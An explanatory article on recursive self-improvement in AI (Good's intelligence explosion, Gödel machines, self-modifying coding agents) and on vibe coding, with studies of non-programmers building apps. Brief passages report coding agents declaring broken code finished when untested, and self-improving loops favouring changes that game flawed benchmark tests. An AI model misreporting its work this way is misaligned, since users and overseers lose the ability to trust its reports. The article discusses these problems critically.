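# AI-written code, vibe coding and recursive self-improvement

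## What recursive self-improvement and programming in plain language mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next one. The idea dates from the 1960s and for decades was mostly limited to theory and small experiments. Programming in plain language is much newer. A person tells an AI system what a program should do, runs the result and asks for changes, without reading the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this practice "vibe coding" in February 2025. Both became practical at about the same time because, from 2024, language models got good enough at writing code that works.

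### Models, scaffolds and coding agents

A language model is a large neural network that predicts how a text continues. If someone asks for a function that sorts a list, the model continues the request with the code. Its abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed until someone trains the model again. On its own, a model only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or run a program.

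The scaffold, an ordinary program around the model, supplies the rest. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, divide it into prompts (standing instructions to the model), memory, tools that the model may call, and control logic that decides what happens next. Their notation for the whole system comes down to

A = (weights, scaffold)

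A coding agent is a system of this kind whose tools let it read files, edit them and run commands. Given a bug report, it searches for the relevant file, tries an edit, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, often for dozens of steps.

Vibe coding and self-improvement both depend on a model's ability to write working code, because a model's scaffold and the software that trains it are also code. Someone who cannot program can get a usable app from a model only if the app runs without a programmer's repairs. The same model, given the source files of its own scaffold, can rewrite the tools and control logic it runs on. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, give this as the reason coding agents are a practical place to study self-improvement. Weights are harder to change, because there are billions of them and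 nobody edits them one by one. A model can affect them only indirectly, for instance by producing training data or writing training code. In both vibe coding and self-improvement, bad code can survive because nobody looked at it. A vibe coder judges an app by trying it out, and most self-improving coding agents choose among their own versions by results on a set of tasks.

### How a benchmark scores a code change

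The tasks usually come from a benchmark, which fixes them and the scoring rule so that different systems can be compared fairly. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known benchmark for software repair, *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks.

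One of them concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the bug report, Django accepted usernames with an invisible line break at the end because it checked each name against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The maintainers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

An agent attempting this task gets the text of the report and the whole repository as it stood before the repair, and returns an edit. The scoring program applies the edit and runs two sets of tests that the agent has never seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should now pass. In this case, one would submit a name with a trailing line break and check that the code rejects it. Tests in the second set passed before and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. A task counts as solved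 only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

Most of the tasks are larger than this one. On average, the report is 195 words long, the repository has 438,000 lines, and the maintainers' own repair changes about 33 of them. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

By early 2026 the best models solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for OpenAI. OpenAI then stopped reporting the score. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tasks and leaked answers. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably and found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. With that many of the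 500 tasks faulty, a model relying on skill alone would struggle to score much above 84%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced the maintainers' fix for the username task, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier, which means that the fix was in its training data.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Newer benchmarks use fresh tasks. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests whose reference solutions alter a median of 471 lines, and a grader gives partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Pigott picked tasks that are hard for current models, so these scores are not comparable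 with the SWE-bench percentages.

Many self-improving systems keep or discard changes to themselves based on benchmark results, so if the tests reward the wrong thing, the systems will favor the wrong changes.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to the Gödel machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers restates the idea as each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one. Good thought it "more probable than not" that the first ultraintelligent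 machine would be built in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

The first step of Good's argument is hard to dispute because it nearly follows from his definition. An intelligence explosion also requires that better designs remain possible to find, and that the difficulty of finding them not grow faster than the designer's ability. The definition guarantees neither condition, so a series of machines could approach a ceiling even if each were better than the last.

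Good also didn't say how a machine would do this. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat made an early attempt with EURISKO, a program that stored its own rules of thumb as pieces of code it could modify and test. Its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and threw out unproductive rules, according to a survey by Ren and colleagues that follows a 1987 criticism by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

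Schmidhuber later proposed a machine that would need no such user. The design in Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts with a program in two parts, one that acts in the world to earn reward and one that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms: formal statements about the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites of the program along with attempted proofs, until it proves that

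expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

Then, and only then, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, the proof searcher included.

The right-hand side of that inequality is the value of leaving the code as it is and going on with the search, so it already includes any better rewrite that might turn up later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another one, and Schmidhuber calls it "globally optimal", relative to the axioms and the utility function. The proof must also account for every later rewrite that the present one affects. So if its axioms were true, a Gödel machine would never make a change that helped at first but spoiled its ability to improve later.

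The machine must pass over any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Some benefits are unprovable even in principle because, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber does not think this should worry anyone, since people could not do much better in such cases. The difficulty of finding proofs in practice is a bigger obstacle. Schmidhuber's examples of easy proofs are small, such as showing that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worthwhile. Ten years on, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) described the machine as still awaiting implementation, and the proof about all future rewrites as "extremely hard indeed". It is difficult to see how anyone would begin such a proof for a system that contains a language model. Whether a reworded prompt will lead an agent to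 fix more bugs depends on billions of weights and on bugs that nobody has reported yet, and no one has axioms from which to derive the answer.

One can, however, try the new prompt and count the bugs. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses experimental evidence instead of proof.

### What a loop can change

In a self-improvement loop, a system proposes a change, something tests it, and the better version goes into the next round. These loops differ most in what they change, and there are five main possibilities.

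The smallest scale of self-improvement is a single answer. A model drafts a reply, criticises it and writes a better one, but its weights and scaffold stay the same, so the improvement doesn't carry over to the next question. Definitions differ on whether this counts as self-improvement. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) include extra computation on one problem, although it typically leaves no lasting change in the model. Ren and colleagues, in their survey, require a change to the weights or the scaffold that lasts beyond the task.

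When an agent changes its scaffold, for example by rewriting a prompt or adding a tool for searching files, every later task benefits. Such changes are quick to make and easy to undo. Changing the weights is slower and more expensive. It involves training the agent further on its own graded attempts at many tasks, which can alter its behaviour across all tasks.

The remaining two kinds of loop extend beyond the agent. One changes the training infrastructure, the software and hardware used to produce models. For example, a model might write a faster routine for multiplying matrices on a chip. This doesn't make that model more skilled, but it makes the next one cheaper to train. The widest loop covers the work of a whole laboratory, where people and AI agents choose experiments, write the code and interpret the results to produce a better model, which then joins in the work.

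Wider improvement loops include more people, which makes it less clear that a system is improving itself. In self-improvement, the system itself makes a lasting change that raises its performance. The change is recursive only if it also makes the system better at improving. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey centred on robots, proposes a strict test for this, in which the changed improvement process and a frozen copy of the old one each attempt the next improvement, and the changed one must do better. Most of the work it reviews achieves self-improvement, but few systems make a recursive update. When people choose the goals and judge the results while AI does part of the work, the process is assisted engineering. It can speed up AI research a great deal, but the improvement stops if the people stop working.

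### Four questions for every case

Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. What does the loop change?
2. Who or what is the evaluator, deciding which change to keep?
3. Is the improved system better at making the next improvement?
4. Do the gains continue or level off?

A toy example is a script that compresses files and tunes its one setting, the size of the blocks in which it reads a file. Every night it tries half and double the current size on the same hundred sample files, times each run, and saves the fastest setting. Suppose it starts at 64 kilobytes and takes 50 seconds. After the first night it uses 128 kilobytes and takes 41 seconds, and after the second it uses 256 kilobytes and takes 38 seconds. On the third night 512 kilobytes turns out to be slower, so the script stays at 256 kilobytes permanently.

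The loop changes one number in the scaffold, which is the whole script because there is no model here. The evaluator is a stopwatch and a hundred files that a person picked. If all the files are photographs, the winning setting may work poorly for text. The gains levelled off after two nights. This is self-improvement, since the script makes a lasting change to itself without help, but it is not recursive. The script has become faster at compressing but no better at tuning, since it still halves and doubles the number as it did on the first night.

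Now suppose the script can also rewrite its search rule, and it replaces doubling with steps of ten percent. The new rule finds a setting near 280 kilobytes that takes 37 seconds, while a frozen copy with the old rule stays at 38. The script passes the strict test for recursive self-improvement, but the improvement is one second. Its progress will soon level off again, because compressing a hundred files always takes some time. Answering yes to the third question therefore doesn't settle the fourth. If a programmer instead read the timings each morning and decided what the script should try next, the files might compress even faster, but that would be assisted engineering.

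## Karpathy's "vibe coding" post and the tools that build software from a description

On 2 February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led AI work at Tesla, described on X a way of programming in which he could "forget that the code even exists". *Word* (O'Toole, 2025), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the full post. Karpathy dictated his requests to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, and hardly touched the keyboard. For example, he would ask it to halve the padding on a sidebar because he was too lazy to find the setting. He accepted every change Cursor proposed and no longer read the diffs, which show the lines each change adds and removes. When the program failed, he pasted in the error message without comment, which usually fixed the problem. Otherwise he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it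 went away. The code grew beyond what he understood, which he thought acceptable for throwaway weekend projects.

Karpathy is an expert programmer who chose not to read the code, and he could still read it if a project broke badly. Within weeks, "vibe coding" also covered people who couldn't read code at all. O'Toole quotes an article of 27 February 2025 by Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who could not write a line of Python. Roose had made a tool that summarises podcasts, and an app that uses the contents of his fridge to help him decide what to pack for his son's school lunch. If one of these broke badly, he could only ask the model again.

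### From a sentence to a running app

Cursor runs on the user's computer and shows the project's files. Replit and Lovable run in a web browser, where the user types into a chat beside a live preview of the app. All three are coding agents and go through much the same steps.

The tool sends the model the user's sentence along with standing instructions that the user didn't write, such as which web framework to prefer. The model plans which pages the app needs, what data it must store and which outside services it will call. Then it writes the files, often a dozen or more for one sentence. The tool saves them, installs the ready-made packages they depend on and starts the program. If the program crashes, the model reads the error and repairs the code, so the user doesn't have to copy and paste error messages as Karpathy did. Once the app runs, the user tries it and asks for changes.

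The last step is deployment, which puts the app on a server where other people can reach it. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud Run for AI-assisted developers and vibe coders*, Google's service for this packs the code and everything it depends on into a container, a standard package that runs the same way on any machine. A small app can reach a working preview quickly. A VentureBeat reporter typed a short description of a dice-rolling app into Google's AI Studio and had it running in 65 seconds.

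Users can decide how often the tool stops to ask them, and PPC Land's explainer *vibe coding* lists the usual settings. Auto-accept applies every change without confirmation, a planning mode makes the agent write a plan before it changes any files, and permission prompts pause risky actions such as deleting data. Supervised work becomes vibe coding, roughly, when the user switches auto-accept on and the other two off. Retries cost money because most tools bill for the text that the model processes. Google added spending caps to AI Studio in March 2026 after some developers reported charges of more than $70,000.

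Suppose the organiser of a running club asks for "a sign-up page where new members enter an email address and a password". The first version and two rounds of correction might go like this:

| The organiser writes | The organiser sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | A tidy form with a "Join" button | The first attempt crashed because a package was missing. The tool installed it and restarted. The model also chose to store passwords as readable text. |
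| "I pressed Join and got: column email_address does not exist" | The form answers "Welcome!" | The form and the database used different names for the same piece of data. The model renamed one of them. |
| "My friend just signed up twice" | A second attempt gets "You are already a member" | The new check compares addresses letter by letter, so Ana@example.org and ana@example.org still make two accounts. |

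Both corrections worked as far as the organiser could tell. She may notice the remaining fault in the duplicate check when a member types a capital letter. But using the page won't show her that passwords are stored as readable text, because a form that stores them safely looks and behaves the same. To find that fault, someone has to look at the code or the database, or know enough to ask the model about it.

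Karpathy ran into a similar fault when he built a real product. *Vibe coding MenuGen* describes his app, which takes a photo of a restaurant menu and generates a picture of each dish. Claude wrote all the code. Customers logged in with a Google account and bought credits through a separate payment company, and Claude's code matched payments to accounts by email address. Anyone who gave the payment company a different address would have paid and received nothing. A quick test using the same address for both would have passed, and Karpathy caught the mistake only because he was watching what Claude wrote.

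Most of his trouble was outside the code, though. The web page appeared so fast that he felt 80% done when he was closer to 20%. He then had to open accounts with separate companies for image generation, hosting, login and payments, and copy secret keys between them. After the first deployment the site did not work for an hour, because the keys were in a file that is correctly kept only on the developer's machine. He wished for a platform with all of this already set up. Several companies now sell something close to it. VibeTested's *Best AI app builder for beginners* (2026) lists Lovable and Base44 as including the database and server side, and Replit as building and hosting in one place. It lists Lovable's paid plans as starting at $25 a month. Such a platform would have spared Karpathy the lost hour, but it would not have prevented the faulty payment matching.

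### COBOL, spreadsheets and low-code tools

People have tried to open programming to non-programmers since the 1950s. The designers of COBOL, a business language from 1959, wanted programs that a manager could read, with statements such as `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY`. But a manager could follow that line without knowing how to write the next one, because COBOL's English words had to follow a rigid grammar and the computer rejected anything that didn't.

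Spreadsheets did far better from 1979 on. Millions of people write formulas without thinking of it as programming, partly because the result appears in the cell at once. But spreadsheets only work for problems that fit a grid. Low-code tools let people assemble an app by dragging ready-made parts into place, but they restrict users to the platform's templates, as Tech Jack Solutions notes in a comparison with vibe coding.

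With all of these, the user has to state everything the machine needs in a form it accepts, but a language model will act on an instruction with most of the details missing. The running club's organiser never mentioned a database, and the model supplied one. In Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, the computer scientist Matt Welsh compares giving a model such an instruction to asking somebody to pick up grapefruit at the store. Nobody explains how to walk there or how to pay.

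The model also decided how to store the passwords. It guesses at whatever the user leaves out, and the user may not know there was anything to decide. The same sentence can also produce different programs on different days, whereas a spreadsheet formula gives the same answer every time. The software author Martin Fowler (2026) warns in *Vibe Coding* that a request for one improvement can easily introduce errors in parts of the program that should not have changed.

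### What counts as vibe coding

Six weeks after Karpathy's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were already using the term for any code written with AI. He reserves it for unreviewed code. If a developer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, Willison considers it ordinary software development, even if a model wrote it. He feared that the loose usage would give a false picture of what careful programmers can do with AI. Fowler also reserves the term for code that nobody looks at. He calls the supervised kind "agentic programming" and wants to distinguish the two because they have different consequences.

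Other writers use the term much more broadly. IBM's *What is vibe coding?* (Harkar, 2025) applies it to prompting AI tools for code instead of writing it by hand, whether or not anyone reads the result. Google Cloud's explainer, as summarised in *Vibe Coding Explained*, distinguishes "pure" vibe coding, in which the user trusts the output completely, from "responsible AI-assisted development", in which the user reviews, tests and understands the code. Willison says that the second is not vibe coding.

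People still use the term in different ways. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 articles, papers and posts. Of the 239 that gave some account of what the term means, 69% described it as turning natural language into code and 24% as AI-assisted development in general (a source could count under both). Even people who say they are vibe coding often break the strict rule. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers built software while thinking aloud. The programmers all described their work as vibe coding, yet they scanned the generated code, tested it and sometimes edited it by hand. Karpathy himself wrote, in a reply that Willison reproduced in March 2025, that he rarely vibe coded fully and more often still looked at the code.

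Two kinds of user don't fit these definitions. One is the professional who only skims the code, as Willison was doing by May 2026. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he admits that he no longer reviews every line his coding agent writes, even for software that other people depend on. He compares this to using a service built by another team in a large company, where he would read the documentation, try the service and open its code only if something went wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because a model, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. Fowler's definition requires not looking at any of the code, so it doesn't cover someone who skims. Skimming also doesn't meet the conditions that Willison set for ordinary software development in 2025.

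The other is the novice who reads every line without understanding any of it. On a literal reading of Fowler's definition she isn't vibe coding, because she has looked at the code, but she had no basis for rejecting it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' own accounts, describes the result: people who can build a product but cannot debug it, and some who leave the checking to the tool that wrote the code.

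Siddeeq and colleagues' stricter definition handles both cases better because it requires that the developer accept or reject the output mainly from its observed behaviour. This is again the evaluator question of what decides whether a change stays. The novice can judge a change only by running the app, so she is vibe coding even if she spends a long time looking at the files. The professional is vibe coding only in the parts he ran without reading the code closely enough to reject a bad line.

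On this reading, one program can contain both kinds of work. Rick Brewster, who has worked on the image editor Paint.NET for more than 20 years, had Claude write a replacement for a Windows graphics component so that the program could run on Linux. In a September 2026 statement included in Willison's *104 posts tagged "vibe-coding"*, Brewster says he could not possibly review the 180,000 lines Claude wrote. The rest of Paint.NET has about 700,000. He looked closely enough to find memory management mistakes and some bad design decisions in the new code, but he still calls most of it vibe-coded.

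### Adoption figures

Figures on the spread of vibe coding are hard to interpret because the term has at least two meanings. The best-known figures also come from companies with a commercial interest in it. *Agentic Coding*, a retrospective on the first year, repeats two of them. Lovable claimed in 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, claimed that a quarter of the firms in its winter 2025 group had codebases that were 95% AI-generated. Communications of the ACM cites Alphabet's report in late 2024 that AI generated about a quarter of Google's new code.

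None of this evidence measures how many people vibe code in the narrow sense. Lovable's revenue shows that many people pay to try building an app, but not how many end up with one that works, which is a question for controlled studies. The start-up founders may have read all of their code or none of it. Alphabet's figure predates the term "vibe coding" and covers the work of professional engineers, so it is a measure of AI-assisted programming. Siddeeq and colleagues found more reports of prototypes than of software in regular use, which fits Karpathy's original advice about weekend projects.

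### Agentic engineering and the practice in late 2026

Karpathy kept writing most of his own code for much of 2025. In the autumn he still said of coding agents, "They just don't work," according to The Decoder. He changed his mind within about three months. Analytics Drift's *Karpathy Declares Vibe Coding Obsolete, Introduces Agentic Engineering* reports that he wrote roughly 80% of his code himself in November 2025 and delegated 80% to agents in December. Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) dates the change to the same weeks and attributes it mostly to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, together with the Claude Code agent.

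A year after the first post, Karpathy proposed the term "agentic engineering" for the professional version of vibe coding. gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reprints the post, dated 4 February 2026. Karpathy, as quoted by stephenvantran (2026), describes an engineer who writes no code directly 99% of the time and instead directs agents and oversees their work. *Agentic Engineering* (2026), by the engineer Addy Osmani, describes a routine of writing a specification before prompting, splitting the work into small tasks, and reviewing each change as strictly as a colleague's. Osmani considers testing the biggest difference from vibe coding. With good tests, an agent can keep trying until its code passes, but without them it will report broken code as finished.

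The new name did not keep the two practices separate for long, as Willison's admission three months later shows. A Google whitepaper from June 2026, summarised in Ministry of Testing's *The New SDLC With Vibe Coding* (2026), places both on one spectrum.

Vibe coding in the narrow sense has become much more capable. In 2025 a user typically asked for one change after another. In the autumn of 2026 Willison gave Claude Opus 5.5 a short description of a game about telling trees apart and told it to make the game fun and beautiful. The model worked for three hours and seven minutes, then returned a spot-the-difference game with music, animation and achievements. Willison regards October 2026 as a turning point for vibe-coded games, comparable to November 2025 for professional programming. According to Seroter, Google's Antigravity, a rival coding tool, can split a job among several agents, each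 with its own name, which work at the same time and post messages for one another.

Some people now build software they would otherwise have bought. In *Vibe coding, one year later*, the historian Tom Scheinfeldt (2026) describes using the same app for years to log his swimming, until its developers decided to drop the version for individuals. None of the alternatives could turn his typed notes into data, so he built a replacement with Claude, and he now thinks he may never buy an app again.

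Many others publish what they make. A reviewer of Apple software writes in Six Colors' *Sorry, new developers, it's vibecodetown* (2026) that he gets three to five emails a day promoting new apps, and that a colleague gets dozens. It has become hard to tell from the outside which ones are good. A long history of changes, clear documentation and a full set of tests used to be signs that a programmer had taken care over a project, but Willison can now produce all of them in half an hour. He says he can no longer judge even his own projects by them. He looks instead for evidence that somebody has used the program every day for a couple of weeks.

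## Studies of who succeeds at programming without reading code

The claim that plain language has opened programming to everyone combines three claims. More people may be able to start a program, which means getting something to run. More may be able to finish one, so that it does what they wanted even in cases they didn't try at first. And more may be able to maintain one, repairing and changing it for as long as somebody depends on it. The running club's organiser started her sign-up page in minutes, but it was unfinished because it stored passwords as readable text, and she could maintain it only by asking the model again.

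There is good evidence that more people can start a program. More people can also finish small ones, though in most of the documented cases someone who could code was available. Hardly anyone has studied whether non-programmers can maintain what they make, and the most closely related experiments are discouraging.

### Getting a first version to run

In early 2025, a Dutch journalism student who had never worked with code took about an hour to build a tool for studying misinformation. *Vibe coding before the trend* (van Bokhorst and Suilen, 2026), written by the two lecturers who ran the session, reports on 107 written reflections from four groups of students. Half of the students were studying computing, and the rest were taking marketing, communication or journalism courses.

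The students were good at saying what they wanted, though the lecturers had expected prompting to be the hard part. They got stuck on files and folders. Some could not find where Cursor was installed on their computer, and others opened their project in the wrong directory. Browser-based tools have since removed much of this trouble. The lecturers were in the room to help, and they don't know whether the students kept using the tools afterwards.

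A larger survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), supports the same claim. It covered 162 people: 54 non-developers with no programming training, 54 novices who had done a course or small projects, and 54 professionals. Of the three groups, non-developers agreed most strongly that vibe coding lets them build software they otherwise could not have built, and 46% of them code only this way. The survey included only people who already vibe code, so it doesn't show what share of the public would manage it.

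### Which skills go with success

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that 75% of the company's customers never write a line of code. That figure doesn't show how many of them end up with a working app. The three researchers, at ETH Zürich, ran a laboratory study to find out which skills are associated with success at vibe coding.

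The researchers recruited 100 students from universities in Zürich. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to search for a flattering result later. The students worked in a purpose-built tool laid out like Lovable, in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code. The tool blurred the code as it appeared, so the students couldn't read or edit it.

The researchers gave students a working sample app to explore instead of a written description, which students could have pasted into the chat. The students therefore had to describe the app's behaviour in their own words. The researchers asked eight outside experts to propose one task each and then rate one another's proposals anonymously. Three proposals scored well on every scale, including realism, difficulty and clarity. Two of them, an exam scheduler and a course-registration site, were so similar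 that the researchers merged them. The third was a meal planner. The students had to rebuild one of the two resulting apps and add features to the other. The researchers designed the remaining task themselves, using a toy app whose labels gave no hint of its purpose, so that the model could not rely on information about familiar kinds of app, such as meal planners.

One of the researchers graded every app without knowing whose it was, giving each core feature one of four ratings from "not acceptable" to "exceeds expectations". Colours and layout did not count. The average student earned 45% of the possible marks and the best earned 83%, although several students ran out of time close to a correct solution.

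The students also took three tests. The first had 12 questions about programming, written in pseudocode so that knowing a particular language gave no advantage. The second had 16 general reasoning puzzles. The third was a writing test, in which they had 20 minutes to explain a technical concept to an educated non-expert. Two independent graders marked the essays.

| Test | Correlation with vibe coding | After controlling for general reasoning |
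|---|---|---|
| Computer science | .39 | .28 |
| Writing | .29 | .19 (not statistically significant) |
| General reasoning | .35 | |

A correlation measures how well one score predicts the other along a straight line, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variance, or spread in the scores, that the two have in common. For computer science this is .39 × .39, or about 15%. The other 85% is associated with other things, such as reasoning ability, time pressure and luck. If the scores follow a bell curve and we pick two of the students at random, the one who did better on the computer science test will also be the better vibe coder about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

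Writing skill accounts for about 8% of the variance in vibe coding performance. It barely overlaps with the other skill measured, so the two together account for more of the variance, about 21%, than either does alone.

People who reason well tend to do well on most tests, which could produce these correlations even if computer science and writing skills contributed nothing. The researchers therefore removed the part of each score that the reasoning test predicts and correlated what was left. The correlation for computer science was still .28. For writing, it fell to .19, with a margin of error that includes zero, so good writers may have done better only because they also reason well. However, the reasoning test was not very consistent in this group, so this method removed too little of the effect of reasoning, and the true correlation for computer science may be somewhat below .28.

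Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science might help people who never see the code by teaching them to break a problem into parts, or by giving them the right words for what they want. Experience with chatbots doesn't explain the link, because the most frequent users of language models did slightly worse. A member of the expert panel graded everyone's prompts, and prompt quality correlated with the results at .48, more strongly than any of the three tests did. Better writers wrote better prompts, which accounts for about half of the link between writing and vibe coding. But the study measured everything at one point in time, so it can't show that a course in computer science or writing would make anyone a better vibe coder.

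The study's results also can't be generalized to the public, because students needed an introductory computer science course, some experience of using language models for programming, and advanced English to take part. The sample therefore left out the people whom vibe coding is supposed to have let into programming. Leaving out the low end of a scale usually makes a correlation smaller, so computer science could matter more among the general public, but we can't estimate how much more from these 100 students. The correlation of .39 also reflects only how students did relative to one another, so it would stay the same if a new model doubled every student's marks. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and the 45% average would probably be higher with the models of late 2026.

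### How non-developers check the result

Fawzy and colleagues did include people without any training, but they asked about habits and did not test skill. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The median answers were:

| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can build things I otherwise couldn't | 5 | 4 | 3 |
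| I use it to learn new languages or frameworks | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| I let the AI write nearly everything | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| I run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The code is often fragile | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| After an error I prompt again and don't debug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Professionals, novices and non-developers all like the speed, and the differences between them on fragility are small enough to be chance. Non-developers know about as well as professionals that the code may be bad, but they lack a way to act on it. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often". Non-developers' answers were spread over the lower frequencies, and theirs was the only group in which anyone answered "never".

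Non-developers get stuck when prompting again stops working, because they can't look for the fault in the code themselves. Fawzy and colleagues call vibe coding "partially democratising" because it spreads the ability to produce code more widely than the ability to judge it.

The label "non-developer" may matter less than practice. Once the researchers accounted for how long people had used the tools and how many hours a week they coded without AI, the label no longer predicted how often people checked code or prompted again. People who coded more without AI checked code more often. None of these measures clearly predicted who gave up on debugging.

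All of these findings are self-reported. The groups gave similar answers when asked whether they test or review code carefully, but a professional may take "carefully" to mean reading the code, while a non-developer may take it to mean clicking through the app. The groups are also not clearly separated, since a quarter of the 96 people who classified themselves twice, four weeks apart, chose a different group the second time.

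Practitioners' public accounts are more positive. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, 64% of 132 reported experiences involved instant success and only 11% involved a breakdown or an abandoned project. In the survey, by contrast, the median respondent in all three groups was neutral on whether everything often "just works". People are probably more likely to post about an app that worked than one that failed.

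### What people built and who repaired it

*Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day hackathon in Brazil in which 31 undergraduates competed in nine teams. The teams had five hours between submitting an idea and presenting what they had built. One winning team made a recruitment site that turns job assessments into short missions for neurodivergent applicants. Another made a map of safe places and events for LGBT people.

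Of the 27 students who answered the exit survey, 19 called their app mostly or completely functional, but only three thought it had no bugs. Students reported trouble joining separate screens into one app and features that worked only some of the time. Teams made up entirely of computing students fixed bugs by hand. One such team sorted its bugs into those a prompt could fix and those that needed manual work.

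The organisers concluded that non-programmers contributed meaningfully and sometimes produced results comparable to programmers'. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the 27 respondents came from outside computing, and the mixed teams included computing students, so a mixed team's success doesn't show that its film or literature student would have finished alone. The students also graded their own apps, and the organisers had no plans to continue the projects. One literature student later made a website about language technology for her fellow students, which is encouraging but only a single case.

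Clinicians describe two tools for eye care in *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026). One is a calculator that shows how many weeks and days have passed since a patient's last eye injection. It took less than 15 minutes to make, saves about 30 seconds per patient, and is used only by the clinician who developed it. The other, the Cataract Calendar, prints a personal schedule of eye drops for patients recovering from surgery. Its makers built the prototype in Lovable and were moving it to a conventional no-code platform before a pilot.

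The clinicians don't mention either tool breaking or needing repair. But they reviewed the calculator's code by hand before using it, so this was not vibe coding in the strict sense, and the calendar had not yet been in ordinary use in a clinic. The group includes people with a range of programming experience. Their two examples show that a doctor can make a small program to fix a small annoyance, but they are weaker evidence about doctors who can't read code.

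Under the safety rules proposed by Ong and colleagues, a tool for one's own use, with no patient data and no effect on treatment, needs only its maker's testing. Once a department relies on it, a second person should review its logic and a named person should be responsible for maintenance. For anything that patients use or that can influence treatment, the rules require a formal institutional review and strongly recommend a professional developer.

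The best-documented program by a non-programmer comes from *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), a single-person case study in Romania. Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher with no background in software development, wanted an app for managing school trips. She wrote most of a detailed description in Romanian, and her co-author Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, added four technical rules, one of which keeps records in different tables consistent. Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes, with text in good Romanian and plausible sample data.

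Testing it took the two of them more than 24 hours. He examined the database and the queries, and she tested how the app behaved. It correctly refused to enrol the same child twice in one class. It also had these faults:

- The calendar control blocked birth dates before 2013, but the app accepted any date typed in by hand, including one in the future.
- A child's age did not change when someone corrected the birth date.
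- In one table of trip totals, the headings had slipped one column to the left of the data.
- The app accepted the same trip twice, and allowed a trip in the year 1.

The description did not mention duplicate trips or trips in the wrong year. The pair left out the rule about duplicates on purpose, to see whether the tool would add it. But the description stated the birth-date rule plainly, so it is hard to accept their conclusion that the code enforces every rule they requested.

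The app still hadn't been fixed when the paper appeared. The pair were collecting the faults to submit to Google and planned to test a new version later. Meanwhile, Christian Mancas had built a comparable program in Microsoft Access in about four hours. The teacher did start a program, and she got much further than she could have without the model. Someone who knows school trips well can find many of these faults just by using the app. But the teacher had a computer scientist with her from the first description to the last test, and the app still wasn't finished.

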